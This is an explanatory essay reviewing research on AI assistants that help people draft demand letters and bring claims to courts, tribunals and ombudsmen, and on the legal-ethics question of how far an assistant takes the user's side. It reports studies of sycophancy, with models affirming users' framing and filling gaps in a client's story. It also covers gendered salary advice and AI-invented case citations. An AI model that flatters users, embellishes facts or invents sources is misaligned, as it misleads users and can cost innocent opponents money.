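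In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but scored zero on the legal issues. It had accepted the worker's theory of underpayment without checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. A worker who based a demand letter on its memo could have demanded money the employer did not owe. In another case, the client was evasive, and Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with details that strengthened the client's case. It treated a news report as fabricated and a photograph as identifiable, though the client had established neither.

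Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark around clients with mistaken beliefs. The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. The results show that models sometimes overstate a client's case, but the scores don't separate overstating from understating, so we can't tell which is more common.

### Does it matter who is asking?

Zhang and colleagues ran each case with four kinds of client. Models gathered less information and reasoned worse when the client was deferential or reluctant to talk. When the client challenged them, their results were much closer to those with a cooperative client. If real users are similar, a shy tenant may get a worse letter than a pushy one with the same claim.

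Models also give different advice to men and women about what to ask for. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent four models 80,000 requests for job negotiation advice. The candidates had the same qualifications and jobs, and only their first names and pronouns indicated their gender. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915.

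The models also ranked 25 other terms a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation costs higher for men, though the prompts didn't mention children or preferences. In an earlier round of 6,000 open-ended requests that stated the person's gender, the gap in recommended salary was $2,408, again in men's favour.

An assistant's salary advice can also vary with a user's ethnicity or migrant status. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models by asking what salary to request for jobs in Denver, each time stating the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The suggestions were often lower for women, people of colour and refugees. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The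 paper notes that assistants with memory may already know these traits without being told in the prompt.

This evidence is about salary requests, not legal claims, so it does not show that assistants write weaker demand letters for women or refugees. The deposit leaves little room for such a bias, because the sum is $2,000 whoever asks. The risk seems greater when the user has to choose a figure, such as when an employer offers a settlement after a dismissal.

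*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a legal dispute. It asked four models how parents in a divorce case under Czech law should divide their time with their children. One parent always had a problem such as depression, heavy drinking or violence. Some versions called the parents Adam and Eve, and others called them Parent1 and Parent2. The study varied the gender of the parent with the problem, not of the person asking, so it bears only indirectly on whether a mother and a father would get different advice.

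All four models gave the parent with the problem more time on average when that parent was Eve than when it was Adam. Much of this difference may not be due to gender, because Eve had also taken parental leave and earned less, as had Parent2 in the version without names. With Llama 3.3, Eve got three percentage points more than Adam, but Parent2 also got three points more than Parent1, so the names seem to have added nothing. The gap was about five points wider with names for GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 15 points wider for Claude Haiku 4.5.

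The 15-point figure may partly reflect a recording error. When Eve had been violent towards her husband, Claude Haiku 4.5 is recorded as giving her 68% of the children's time, though it gave Parent2 only 30% in the same situation. If the model listed the parents in the opposite order, Eve's real share was 32%, which is about what one would expect. The researchers generally did not keep the models' raw answers in the final dataset, so this is hard to check. They ran no significance tests and call the results preliminary.

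### How one model can make both errors

The relationship advice study found models too timid, and the sycophancy study found them too supportive. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Van Nuenen counted how often a reply backed a decisive step, and found that the same replies were full of phrases validating the user's feelings. Cheng and colleagues counted how often a reply approved of what the user had done. An assistant could be both timid and supportive in one conversation if it told the tenant that she is completely right to be upset and then drafted an email that just checks in, which would make her surer of her claim without helping her get her money.

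The two errors could also affect different users if the model follows the user's mood and framing instead of the merit of the claim. *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier benchmark of sycophancy in personal advice, found that models tend to affirm whichever side of a moral conflict the user takes. Research reviewed in *SWAY* (2026) found that a user's expressions of certainty ("I'm sure") or uncertainty ("I think") can significantly change a model's answer.

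An assistant's advice also depends on the user's role. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), GPT-4o's suggested salary for the same kind of job differed by a median of $23,000 depending on whether the employee or the employer was asking. Some of this difference is appropriate, since the two sides of a negotiation open with different numbers. But a model that also changes its estimate of what is fair or legally due will mislead both sides.

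Suppose 100 people ask an assistant for a letter. Fifty have strong claims and fifty have weak ones, and half of each group are angry while the other half are apologetic. An assistant that matches their mood gets half of the letters wrong, because it softens 25 strong claims and inflates 25 weak ones. Its output still looks balanced, because it writes 50 firm letters and 50 soft ones, the same split as the claims. Making the assistant firmer or gentler across the board would fix some letters and spoil others.

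Text that a user pastes into the chat can also mislead a model. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports tests in which larger models deferred more than smaller ones to misleading legal authority in the prompt. If a tenant pastes in a reply from her landlord that cites a void lease clause or misquotes a statute, the assistant may help her back down. If she pastes in a stranger's confident but mistaken post about triple damages, it may help her ask for too much. In either case, the assistant should check the rule against the statute and ask for the dates and documents before deciding how firm her letter should be.

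## What has happened to people who used AI to press their claims?

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many people have used AI to write letters and to take claims to courts, tribunals and ombudsmen. The largest studies of the results cover US federal courts. A dispute over a $2,000 deposit would rarely get there, because these courts mainly hear cases about federal law, such as discrimination claims, and disputes between people from different states over more than $75,000. Filing costs $405, and the rules are harder to satisfy than in most state courts.

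### More people are suing without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers about 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases had a self-represented party. The share reached 14.5% in the fiscal year ending in September 2024 and 16.8% a year later. The number of cases with a self-represented party rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers hardly changed.

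Nearly all the growth came from people starting lawsuits. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, to 39,167, while cases where only the defendant had no lawyer fell slightly. The growth was concentrated in areas where people already often sued without a lawyer, such as civil rights and employment discrimination. There was little growth in patent or product liability cases, where drafting the complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) is a small part of the work.

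Each self-represented case also now makes more work for the court. These cases used to average 16.9 filings and orders in their first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, the average was 23.3. Because the number of cases also rose, the total number of these entries per court was 158% above its earlier average. Self-represented parties didn't cause all of the increase, since the entries include the other side's filings and the judge's orders. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from an average of 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI as well. Courts still finished about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days.

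### How the researchers detected AI writing

Court records don't show who used a chatbot, so researchers have to infer it from the text. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 1.0% of those from 2023. The share then rose to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% by early 2026. Because the sample is small, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

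The 18% figure covers complaints written by lawyers as well as by people representing themselves, so it doesn't measure how many self-represented people use AI. The sample also comes from a public archive that holds relatively few self-represented cases. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, their rate is higher than 18%.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied only self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints from civil rights cases and a mixed category called "other statutory" cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on how little its sentences varied in length, how many words typical of AI it used and how varied its vocabulary was, then flagged complaints that ranked, on average across the three features, above about three-quarters of the others. Because some people write like this without AI, Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share flagged before ChatGPT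 from the share flagged afterward. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely instead of filling in a court form.

However, the comparison of results uses every flagged complaint. Among closed cases with freely written complaints, 406 of 2,317 (17.5%) were flagged. If AI accounts for about 13.9 percentage points of that, perhaps a fifth of the flagged plaintiffs write in that style without AI. The unflagged group must also include people who rewrote an AI draft or only asked AI for advice. Both errors would tend to hide a real difference between AI users and everyone else.

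### Dismissals and wins

| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Self-represented cases of all types that ended within 180 days | Closed civil rights and other statutory cases with freely written complaints, filed since ChatGPT |
| Comparison | Before and after AI became widely available | AI-flagged and unflagged complaints |
| Dismissed by the court | About 60% before, 63% after | 61.1% flagged, 53.6% unflagged |
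| Settled | About 20% before, 23% after | Not compared |
| Won by the self-represented side | Under 1% of cases in both periods | 6.4% flagged, 8.4% unflagged, counting only cases with a judgment for one side |

The win rates look very different because Shah and Levy divide wins by all cases that ended, including dismissals and settlements, while Cohen-Sasson divides them only by judgments. Cohen-Sasson's percentages correspond to 3 wins in 47 judgments for the flagged group and 28 wins in 333 judgments for the unflagged group. As shares of all closed cases, these wins would be about 0.7% and 1.5%, much closer to Shah and Levy's figure. One more win in the flagged group would have closed the gap between the two groups' published rates.

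Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* misreports the 6.4% as the share of AI-assisted lawsuits that plaintiffs won, which makes winning look several times more common than it was. Winning was also rare before AI. Self-represented federal plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

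The gap in dismissals is better evidence, because it is based on far more cases and is unlikely to be due to chance. Flagged cases also ended more often before the defendant had answered the complaint (47.8% compared with 39.0%). But some of this could be because flagged cases are newer on average, since the share of complaints that were flagged rose steadily. A new case that has already closed probably ended quickly.

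Unfinished cases can make a newer group of cases look much worse than an older one, even when the cases are identical. Suppose half of all cases are dismissed after six months and the other half settle after eighteen months. Among closed cases filed two years ago, half will be dismissals. Among closed cases filed one year ago, all will be dismissals, because the settlements have not happened yet. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges this problem but does not correct for it.

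Shah and Levy avoid this problem by giving every case the same 180 days, and found only a small rise in dismissals. That doesn't contradict Cohen-Sasson. If one complaint in five used AI and those complaints had a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher, the overall rate would rise by just 1.5 points. A drawback of Shah and Levy's window is that few plaintiffs could take a case to trial and win within 180 days.

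The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 for the others. The extra citations may not help much, because a federal judge deciding whether a case can go ahead looks mainly at whether the facts in the complaint make the claim plausible. A worker who says she was sacked because of her age needs to set out who said what and when, and who replaced her. An assistant would probably help her more by asking about these facts than by adding precedents.

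### Did AI cause the rise in lawsuits?

Jason Tashea of the US National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that the research doesn't show that people would have stayed out of court without AI. Consumer debt and defaults rose over the same period, and hardship may have pushed more people into court without lawyers. Self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession, before AI chatbots were available to help people file.

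Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes the same argument at greater length. It also notes that federal agencies cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have left people to sue for themselves.

Debt doesn't explain this rise well. People who fall behind on payments get sued, so debt should have produced more defendants without lawyers, but there were slightly fewer. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The earlier rise was also smaller. It was nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013 according to Law360 Pulse, and 42% between 2008 and 2012 according to the Georgetown response. Filings in 2025 were 79% above their earlier average.

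The retreat in enforcement is a more plausible explanation, because it would lead more people to file the kinds of case that grew. It may well have added to the jump in 2025, but it came too late to explain why the self-represented share had reached 14.5% by September 2024.

The Georgetown response also questions the reliability of AI detectors, partly because they can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI. This seems a small problem here, since Pangram flagged only one in 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, and non-native speakers were presumably suing then too. AI probably caused a good part of the increase, but Tashea is right that nobody knows how many of these people would have stayed out of court without it.

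### Would they have done better without AI?

Even if the dismissal gap is real, it doesn't show that using AI caused anyone to lose a case. Showing that would require knowing how the same claims would have fared without AI, and many of them might never have reached a court.

Suppose that 100 people sue without AI and 10 of them get something. AI then makes it easier to sue, so another 100 people file, and 6 of them get something. The success rate has fallen from 10% to 8%, even though the first 100 did no worse and 6 more people have a remedy. But the other 94 new filers got nothing after spending months on a lawsuit and perhaps $405 on the filing fee.

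Cohen-Sasson suggests why the extra claims might be weaker. Writing a complaint used to be hard work, which put off people who doubted their case. A lawyer might also have warned them that the case was weak, while a chatbot may tell them it is strong. But surveys of everyday legal problems show that people also abandon good claims because they don't know their rights or expect to get nowhere. Easier drafting would bring some of those claims to court too.

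People who had not appeared in the sample before filed 79.4% of the flagged complaints and 70.2% of the unflagged ones, so AI use does seem to go with new plaintiffs. It isn't clear whether their claims were weak. Shah and Levy found that the mix of results hardly changed as the number of cases doubled. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. This suggests that the new cases were not much worse than the old ones.

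Some people probably could not have sued without AI. Nan Zhong, a manager at Google, told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son. None would take the case. He and his son drafted their complaints with AI, and have partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the complaints.

Others may have spoiled a decent claim by using AI. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, described a woman suing his firm's client who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he believes AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer. He can't know that, but his firm represented the other side, so he had no obvious reason to overstate the strength of her claim.

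### Success stories on Reddit

People who write about their own experience with AI are far more positive. Owens and colleagues sorted their 153 Reddit accounts by the kind of opponent and by whether the writer reported a good result or some harm. Leaving out 20 accounts that had no opponent or came from professionals, the results were:

| Opponent | Accounts | Reported a good result | Reported harm |
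|---|---|---|---|
| Individual without a lawyer | 18 | 50.0% | 0% |
| Company or other institution | 68 | 45.6% | 2.9% |
| The state | 16 | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| Individual with a lawyer | 31 | 25.8% | 6.5% |

These percentages correspond to about 53 good results and 5 bad ones, with no clear result in the other 75 accounts. The paper's text gives a different ratio, roughly 20 good results to 1 bad one, but good results far outnumber bad ones on either count.

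Such a ratio is weak evidence of how often AI helps, because people choose whether to post. For example, 1,000 people might use AI in a dispute and 200 succeed. If one in ten of the successful people posts about it but only one in a hundred of the others does, Reddit will have 20 success stories and 8 disappointments. A reader would conclude that AI works about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Owens and colleagues also warn that some posts may be disguised advertising.

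People reported good results in 8 of 31 accounts of disputes with an individual who had a lawyer, compared with 9 of 18 where the individual had none. This fits Galanter's argument that the side with more legal experience has the advantage, but with so few accounts, the difference could be due to chance. The type of dispute may also explain some of it, since people reported success least often in family cases, where the other side may be more likely to have a lawyer, and most often in housing cases.

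The accounts are more useful for showing how a claim can succeed before it reaches court. Several people said a landlord or employer first took them seriously after receiving a letter that looked like a lawyer's. One landlord dropped a fee minutes after getting a letter that cited the law. Owens and colleagues think the form of these letters may work even when the legal argument is wrong. If so, an assistant could get results for a user with no valid claim, which would be unfair to the landlord who gives in.

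### Tribunals and ombudsmen

In Britain, a worker dismissed for certain reasons, such as whistleblowing, can ask an employment tribunal for interim relief, an emergency order that may keep them on full pay until the main hearing. The worker must file within seven days and show a "pretty good chance" of winning, which is a stricter test than showing they will probably win.

Employment tribunals across Great Britain used to receive perhaps 20 applications for interim relief a year in total. According to *Applications for interim relief* (2026), guidance from the tribunals' two senior judges, most offices now receive about 20 a month each, the applications often show signs of AI use, and most fail. Tribunals have to hear them quickly, so they often postpone other people's hearings to make room.

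The guidance says that AI often produces submissions that are too long and miss the main points, when the judge has about an hour to read everything. It doesn't object to AI in principle. It also gives a test that an assistant could apply before drafting. If the employer has an apparently good reason for the dismissal, and the worker has no clear evidence that this reason is false, the application will probably fail. The worker can still pursue the ordinary unfair dismissal claim.

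Published decisions suggest a much smaller increase. *Interim relief*, an analysis by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, found that the number of decisions had roughly trebled since 2023. Cases that settle before the hearing don't produce a decision, so this count misses some of the applicants who may have gained most.

AI is only one possible cause of the wider tribunal backlog. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026) cites official figures showing that new individual claims rose by 39% in 2025/26. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that senior judges think AI has probably made claims more complex and inflated the sums people ask for. But tribunals also completed 12% fewer cases that year, and Labour Hub's *Four years for a hearing* (2026) reports 19% fewer judges than in 2022.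 Employment Tribunals' *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025) record that discrimination and whistleblowing cases, which take longer, had already grown from about 30% of claims to 60% over 10 to 15 years.

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which resolves complaints against British banks and insurers for free, says AI can help people organise a complaint or write in a second language, and that clear complaints are quicker to resolve. It estimates from a small sample that AI contributed to as many as 35% of the replies to its initial assessments. Some of these replies were well argued, but in some types of case, people who relied heavily on AI were less willing to change their position and more likely to ask an ombudsman for a final decision.

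Asking for a final decision is reasonable if the initial assessment was wrong, and the service doesn't report how often these people won. But an AI assistant will probably write a rebuttal for anyone who pastes in an unwelcome assessment and asks for one, whether or not the investigator was right. The assistant should first compare the investigator's reasons with the user's evidence, and tell the user if those reasons look sound. Making the reply longer doesn't help either. The service describes professional representatives who used AI to answer a decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages that contained multiple errors.

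### Invented citations

AI systems sometimes produce references to cases that don't exist. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* cites a database of 1,353 court cases in which somebody got caught misusing AI, and 804 of them (59%) involved people representing themselves. The database doesn't show how common the problem is, because it includes only people who got caught, and nobody knows how many others used AI without trouble.

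Judges have fined lawyers for submitting citations that AI invented. People who represent themselves are less able to spot these, but the British tribunal guidance makes people who use AI responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. Only 17.3% of the Reddit accounts mentioned independently checking the AI's output. One person nearly failed to deliver court papers to the defendant after relying on a court address that the AI had made up.

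The Financial Ombudsman Service has also received references to past decisions that never existed, and warns that inaccurate material may delay a complaint while staff ask about it. *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa* (Wagiet, 2026) reports that complaints to the country's national financial ombudsman scheme often contain plausible but false information, some of it made up by AI.

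An assistant can reduce this risk by giving the user a link and the relevant passage for each source it cites, so she can check them. It can often cite fewer sources, too. The tenant with the missing deposit, for example, needs one section of the California Civil Code and no case law.

### Why AI may help more with a complaint than a lawsuit

Bank customers got relief more often when their complaints looked AI-written, but federal plaintiffs did not win more often when theirs did. This is partly because researchers counted success differently. The study of bank complaints counted any money or corrected record as a success. In federal court, only a judgment counts as a win, so plaintiffs who accept good settlements are not counted as winning. Court records don't show what anyone received in a settlement, so researchers can't apply the same standard to both.

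The two systems also have different requirements. A bank can refund a $35 fee because the complaint is clear and arguing would cost more, even if the customer hasn't proved that a law entitles her to the refund. A federal plaintiff has to show that the court has power to hear the case and then answer a motion to dismiss, usually written by a lawyer. Better writing improves both kinds of document but does not supply missing facts or legal judgment. The tenants in Steinberg's eviction study had the same difficulty, and well-drafted papers did not help them keep their homes.

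AI probably helps most when pressing a claim mainly involves writing. This is a guess, because no study has followed similar claims through both systems.

The deposit claim falls in between, because the tenant would have to prove her case to a judge, but in a short hearing without lawyers. Neither of the federal studies covers state courts, which handle more than 90% of American civil cases, including small claims like hers. Shah and Levy expect the rise in self-represented cases to be even larger there.

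### Claims that never reach a judge

If a landlord pays after getting a tenant's letter, no court will have a record of it, so court records could make AI look worse than it is. Suppose 100 tenants send AI-drafted letters and 60 landlords pay, mostly those with no defence. The other 40 tenants sue, and many lose because their landlords have a defence. Someone who studied only the court records would see a poor success rate and miss the 60 tenants who got their money back.

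Settlement is also common after a lawsuit begins. In the employment tribunals of England and Wales, 72% of judge-led mediations succeed, according to the 2025 minutes. A plaintiff may also drop a federal case because the defendant has paid, and Cohen-Sasson's dismissal figures rightly leave out both settlements and dropped cases. But the study doesn't compare how often flagged and unflagged plaintiffs settled or dropped their cases, so it can't show whether AI helped anyone reach a deal.

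Bad results can go unrecorded too. A tenant may accept $500 of her deposit because an assistant wrongly told her that the landlord could deduct the rest, or miss a filing deadline while she and the landlord exchange long emails. She wouldn't appear in court records, and if she never learned of the mistake, she would have no reason to post about it. To count such cases, researchers would have to recruit people when they first ask for help, check the strength of their claims and follow them until the dispute ends.

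## Should an assistant take the user's side at all?

Whether an assistant should side with its user depends partly on what it owes the user and the person who receives the letter it drafts, so data on results alone can't settle the question. The question matters most when the user hasn't said how firm the letter should be.

### The case for stating the right

The argument for asserting the user's rights by default starts from the fact that the stronger party already has people to argue for it. If the assistant leaves something the law entitles the user to out of her letter, the argument goes, the stronger party keeps money that is hers.

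An insurer with a claims department has people to argue for it, but a retired man who lets one flat probably doesn't. He may ask the same assistant how to reply. A rule of siding with the weaker party can also work against the user. If a company with 300 flats asks for help charging a former tenant $900 for a door, an assistant that helped only weaker parties would have to refuse, even if the tenant broke the door. The assistant usually can't check who is weaker anyway. A user's weakness is a good reason to explain a right she may not know about, but it doesn't make her claim larger.

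Giving both sides an assistant would not necessarily make them equal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer deals in which AI agents bargained for both buyer and seller, and users with the weaker agent lost significant sums to those with the stronger one. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect that even two sides with equal tools would both do more legal work for the same result. They add that, other things being equal, the party with higher costs settles on worse terms. Their main example is the exchange of documents in large American lawsuits, where a lawyer can always ask for more documents. A deposit claim needs only one statute, some dates and a few photographs, so it leaves much less room for extra work.

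The user's claim to the money rests on her own account of what happened, and models are often slow to question such accounts. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark, found that models accepted the user's framing of a personal problem in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for human advisers. Developers have since replaced those models, but a newer test found a related problem.

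Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave models two versions of 1,000 personal conflicts from Reddit. One was the original post, whose writer the forum had judged not at fault, and the other told the story from the other person's side. DeepSeek's model judged neither person at fault in 43% of the pairs through its public chat interface, and in 82.3% through its interface for software developers. A landlord and a tenant who each consulted such a model could both come away sure that the other was wrong. But the models had to give a one-word verdict, so the test can't show how they would do if they could ask questions first.

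An assistant hears only the tenant's side of a deposit dispute, so it should ask whether she left owing rent. But hearing one side is a weak reason to hide her claim from her, because the landlord can answer her letter. If she writes that she has received no statement of deductions, he knows what he would need to produce to prove her wrong. If they still disagreed, a small claims judge would hear them both.

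A tenant may also care about something else more than the money she is owed. If she needs a reference from her landlord by Friday, she might happily wait a month for her deposit. Her right to the deposit includes the freedom not to ask for it, so the right gives the assistant a reason to tell her about the 21-day rule but doesn't settle whether she should use it.

The last step in the argument, that a soft letter shifts money to the stronger party, depends on how landlords react. Suppose 100 landlords have each wrongly kept a tenant's $2,000 deposit. Forty forgot and will pay after any letter, thirty will pay only if the letter cites the rule and sets a deadline, and thirty will pay only if the tenant sues. Friendly letters would recover $80,000 and firm ones $140,000. The $60,000 difference comes entirely from the second group, and nobody has measured whether that group is closer to 30%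 of such landlords or 3%.

A little evidence comes from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents negotiated deals with several terms. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, rather than on how much each side valued the terms. If a landlord's software ever negotiates with a tenant's software, a modest opening could get the tenant a worse deal. With a human landlord, the tenant can send a firmer letter two weeks after the friendly one, so she loses little by starting softly unless she then gives up, as many people do.

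### The case for keeping the peace

The argument for making assistants conciliatory by default is that relationships often outlast disputes, courts have little time, and an assistant that hears only one side may help a user accuse an innocent person.

The relationship clearly matters to the tenant with mould in her flat, but staying silent can also do more harm when a relationship lasts. An employee whose pay is $50 short every week loses $2,600 in a year if she says nothing, and her employer may come to treat the lower figure as agreed. She has to weigh that loss against the risk to her job. An assistant that automatically leaves out the underpayment makes that decision for her without knowing how large the loss or the risk is.

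Court time is scarce, but a demand letter may make a lawsuit unnecessary. It also seems unfair to ask only individuals to save the courts' time. Curl and colleagues report that American debt-collection lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, long before chatbots could draft legal documents. If assistants held back only people who had never sued, companies that sue routinely would get a larger share of judges' time.

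The best of these reasons is the danger to an innocent opponent. A small landlord who gets a letter that reads like a lawyer's may pay money he doesn't owe because he is frightened or can't afford advice. A gentler letter would do him less harm, but it wouldn't correct any mistake the tenant has made, and it could cost her $2,000 if her account is true. Asking her two or three questions protects him better, because the answers might show that she has no claim.

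Advocates of an assertive default also reply that keeping the peace on the stronger party's terms favors that party. The landlord already has the $2,000, and if the tenant sends a vague note that avoids taking sides and nothing happens, the landlord keeps it.

This reply is right about deposits, but its argument depends on who holds the money, not on who is stronger. A patient who disputes an unpaid hospital bill benefits from silence, at least until the hospital sends the debt to a collector, and a firm letter might only draw attention to the account. The assertive letter isn't neutral either, because it takes up the user's claim before anyone has heard the other side. An assistant can't write a letter that favours nobody, so it should at least tell the user what each version would leave out or put at risk.

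The assistant also can't treat a peaceful ending as proof that it did well. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, concludes that reaching an agreement doesn't show that the agent represented that person faithfully. A tenant who accepts $500 and thanks her landlord has reached an agreement, but she may have been owed more.

### The lawyer as friend, and the critics

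Lawyers have argued for decades about how far they may favour a client at other people's expense. In *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), the American law professor Charles Fried compared the lawyer to a "special-purpose friend". People may give their friends more care than they give strangers, even when a stranger needs it more, and Fried thought a lawyer could do the same for a client. "Justice is not all", he wrote (quoted in Kennedy 2025). He thought a lawyer could use a rule that produced an unfair result, because the fault lay with the law, but could not lie to the other side or humiliate them, because those wrongs would be the lawyer's own.

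Fried, who described a lawyer as the client's "special-purpose friend", would presumably let an assistant write the tenant's firm letter without first asking whether the landlord needs the money more. But his reasoning fits an AI system badly because it depends on a person's freedom to choose whom to care about, and an assistant helps everyone who opens the app, possibly including the landlord. Critics also doubted that a relationship that depends on payment should be called friendship, and that objection applies to a subscription service too.

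The philosopher David Luban, in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), argued that a professional role can excuse conduct that would otherwise be wrong only if the role itself is justified. Lawyers usually justify theirs by pointing to the adversary system, in which each side has an advocate and an impartial judge decides between them. Luban found this a weak excuse in most civil cases. It is weaker still for an assistant helping a tenant write to a landlord about a deposit, because the landlord may have no advocate and no judge will read the letter unless the dispute goes further. Luban was readier to accept partisanship on behalf of an individual facing the state or another powerful institution. That would support taking a patient's side against an insurer more than a tenant's side against a landlord who owns one flat.

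Simon (1988), in *Ethical Discretion in Lawyering*, went further and argued that lawyers should seek to "do justice". They should weigh the merits of the client's claim against those of the other side and of other people who need a lawyer. They should also consider how reliable the ordinary procedure is. If a competent judge will hear both parties, the lawyer can rely more on the judge to find the right answer. If the opponent will probably give in, the lawyer is more responsible for whether the result is fair.

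That last point applies well to demand letters, since many of them end the dispute without anyone checking the facts. But an assistant that weighed justice for itself would be judging the landlord without having heard from him. It might also write a weaker letter for a user it didn't quite believe, and she would have no way of knowing. A client who gets such treatment from one lawyer can try another, but a user may get the same judgment from each of the few popular assistants.

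Bradley Wendel, another theorist of legal ethics, offers a standard that is easier to apply. He argues that lawyers should protect what the law entitles the client to, which may be less than she wants and may differ from what the lawyer thinks is fair. Simon (2015), reviewing Wendel's book, objects that this puts social order above justice. The objection matters when a law is bad or unclear, but Wendel's standard gives a sensible answer for an ordinary deposit. The tenant may claim the $2,000 and whatever else the evidence supports, but not $10,000, however badly the landlord behaved, so the assistant doesn't have to judge his character.

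### Which of a lawyer's duties carry over?

The American Bar Association publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with changes. Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice, and lets them discuss moral, economic and social considerations as well as the law. Under the official comment, as it appears in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), clients are entitled to the lawyer's "honest assessment", even when it involves unpleasant facts. The Colorado Bar Association's *Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018) adds that a lawyer should advise clients about reasonable alternatives to a lawsuit.

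This duty applies to an assistant almost unchanged, because candour doesn't require a licence or an investigation. The assistant should tell the tenant with the burned carpet that her $6,000 demand has no apparent basis, but that she may have a fair argument if the landlord charged her for a new carpet when the old one was worn out.

Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of important fact or law to others, but it generally doesn't require them to volunteer facts that would help the opponent. By the same standard, the assistant could leave the burns out of a letter that disputes only the price of the carpet, but it couldn't write that the tenant left the flat undamaged.

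A ban on knowingly stating falsehoods would rarely stop an assistant from repeating one, because an assistant that can't visit the flat or phone the landlord hardly ever knows that a user's story is false. It should therefore follow a stricter standard than the rule requires. It should use only facts the user has given, ask how she knows the important ones, and present them as her account, which comes naturally because she signs the letter.

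Under Rule 3.1, a lawyer may bring a case or argue a point only if there is a non-frivolous basis for it in law and fact. Lawyers may bring claims they expect to lose, and may start before they have all the evidence. An assistant can apply the same low standard to a letter, even though the rule covers only legal proceedings. If it demanded proof before drafting, it would turn away honest people who have lost a receipt. A doubtful claim can still justify a letter that asks the landlord to explain his deductions.

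A lawyer's loyalty to one side is harder for an assistant to adopt. The Model Rules bar a lawyer from representing both sides in the same lawsuit, but an assistant may help a tenant and later her landlord without connecting the two. It can still argue for each of them in separate conversations, as two lawyers would, as long as it doesn't bring her private information into his. It also has to give both of them the same account of the law. Their letters can ask for different things, but the assistant would be giving at least one of them bad advice if it told her that the 21-day rule is strict and told him that a delay is usually fine.

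Legal scholars have proposed duties for AI that would go further. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers who invite users to rely on an assistant owe them loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and shouldn't put commercial interests such as engagement ahead of users' welfare. On that view, flattering an angry tenant to bring her back tomorrow would be disloyal, even if she enjoyed it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes training agents to be loyal to the person they act for, except where loyalty would break the law.

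An assistant may be acting for someone other than the person using it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that a shop's assistant can help a customer and still decline to tell her about a competitor's product, because legally it would be the shop's agent. An insurer's chatbot could likewise help a patient fill in an appeal form without mentioning the outside review she might be entitled to. She can allow for that only if she knows the chatbot acts for the insurer.

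Even a lawyer's loyalty to a client has limits. *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers* notes that many legal doctrines restrict zealous advocacy to protect non-clients or the public, and asks whether lawyers owe a modified loyalty that already includes those people's interests. So an assistant that writes firmly for a tenant but refuses to invent a threat of arrest is no less loyal than a good lawyer would be.

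### One policy, millions of letters

A change to a popular assistant's default could affect millions of disputes, while a lawyer who likes to write stern letters affects a few hundred. The institutions that receive letters written with the assistant will also adapt to them.

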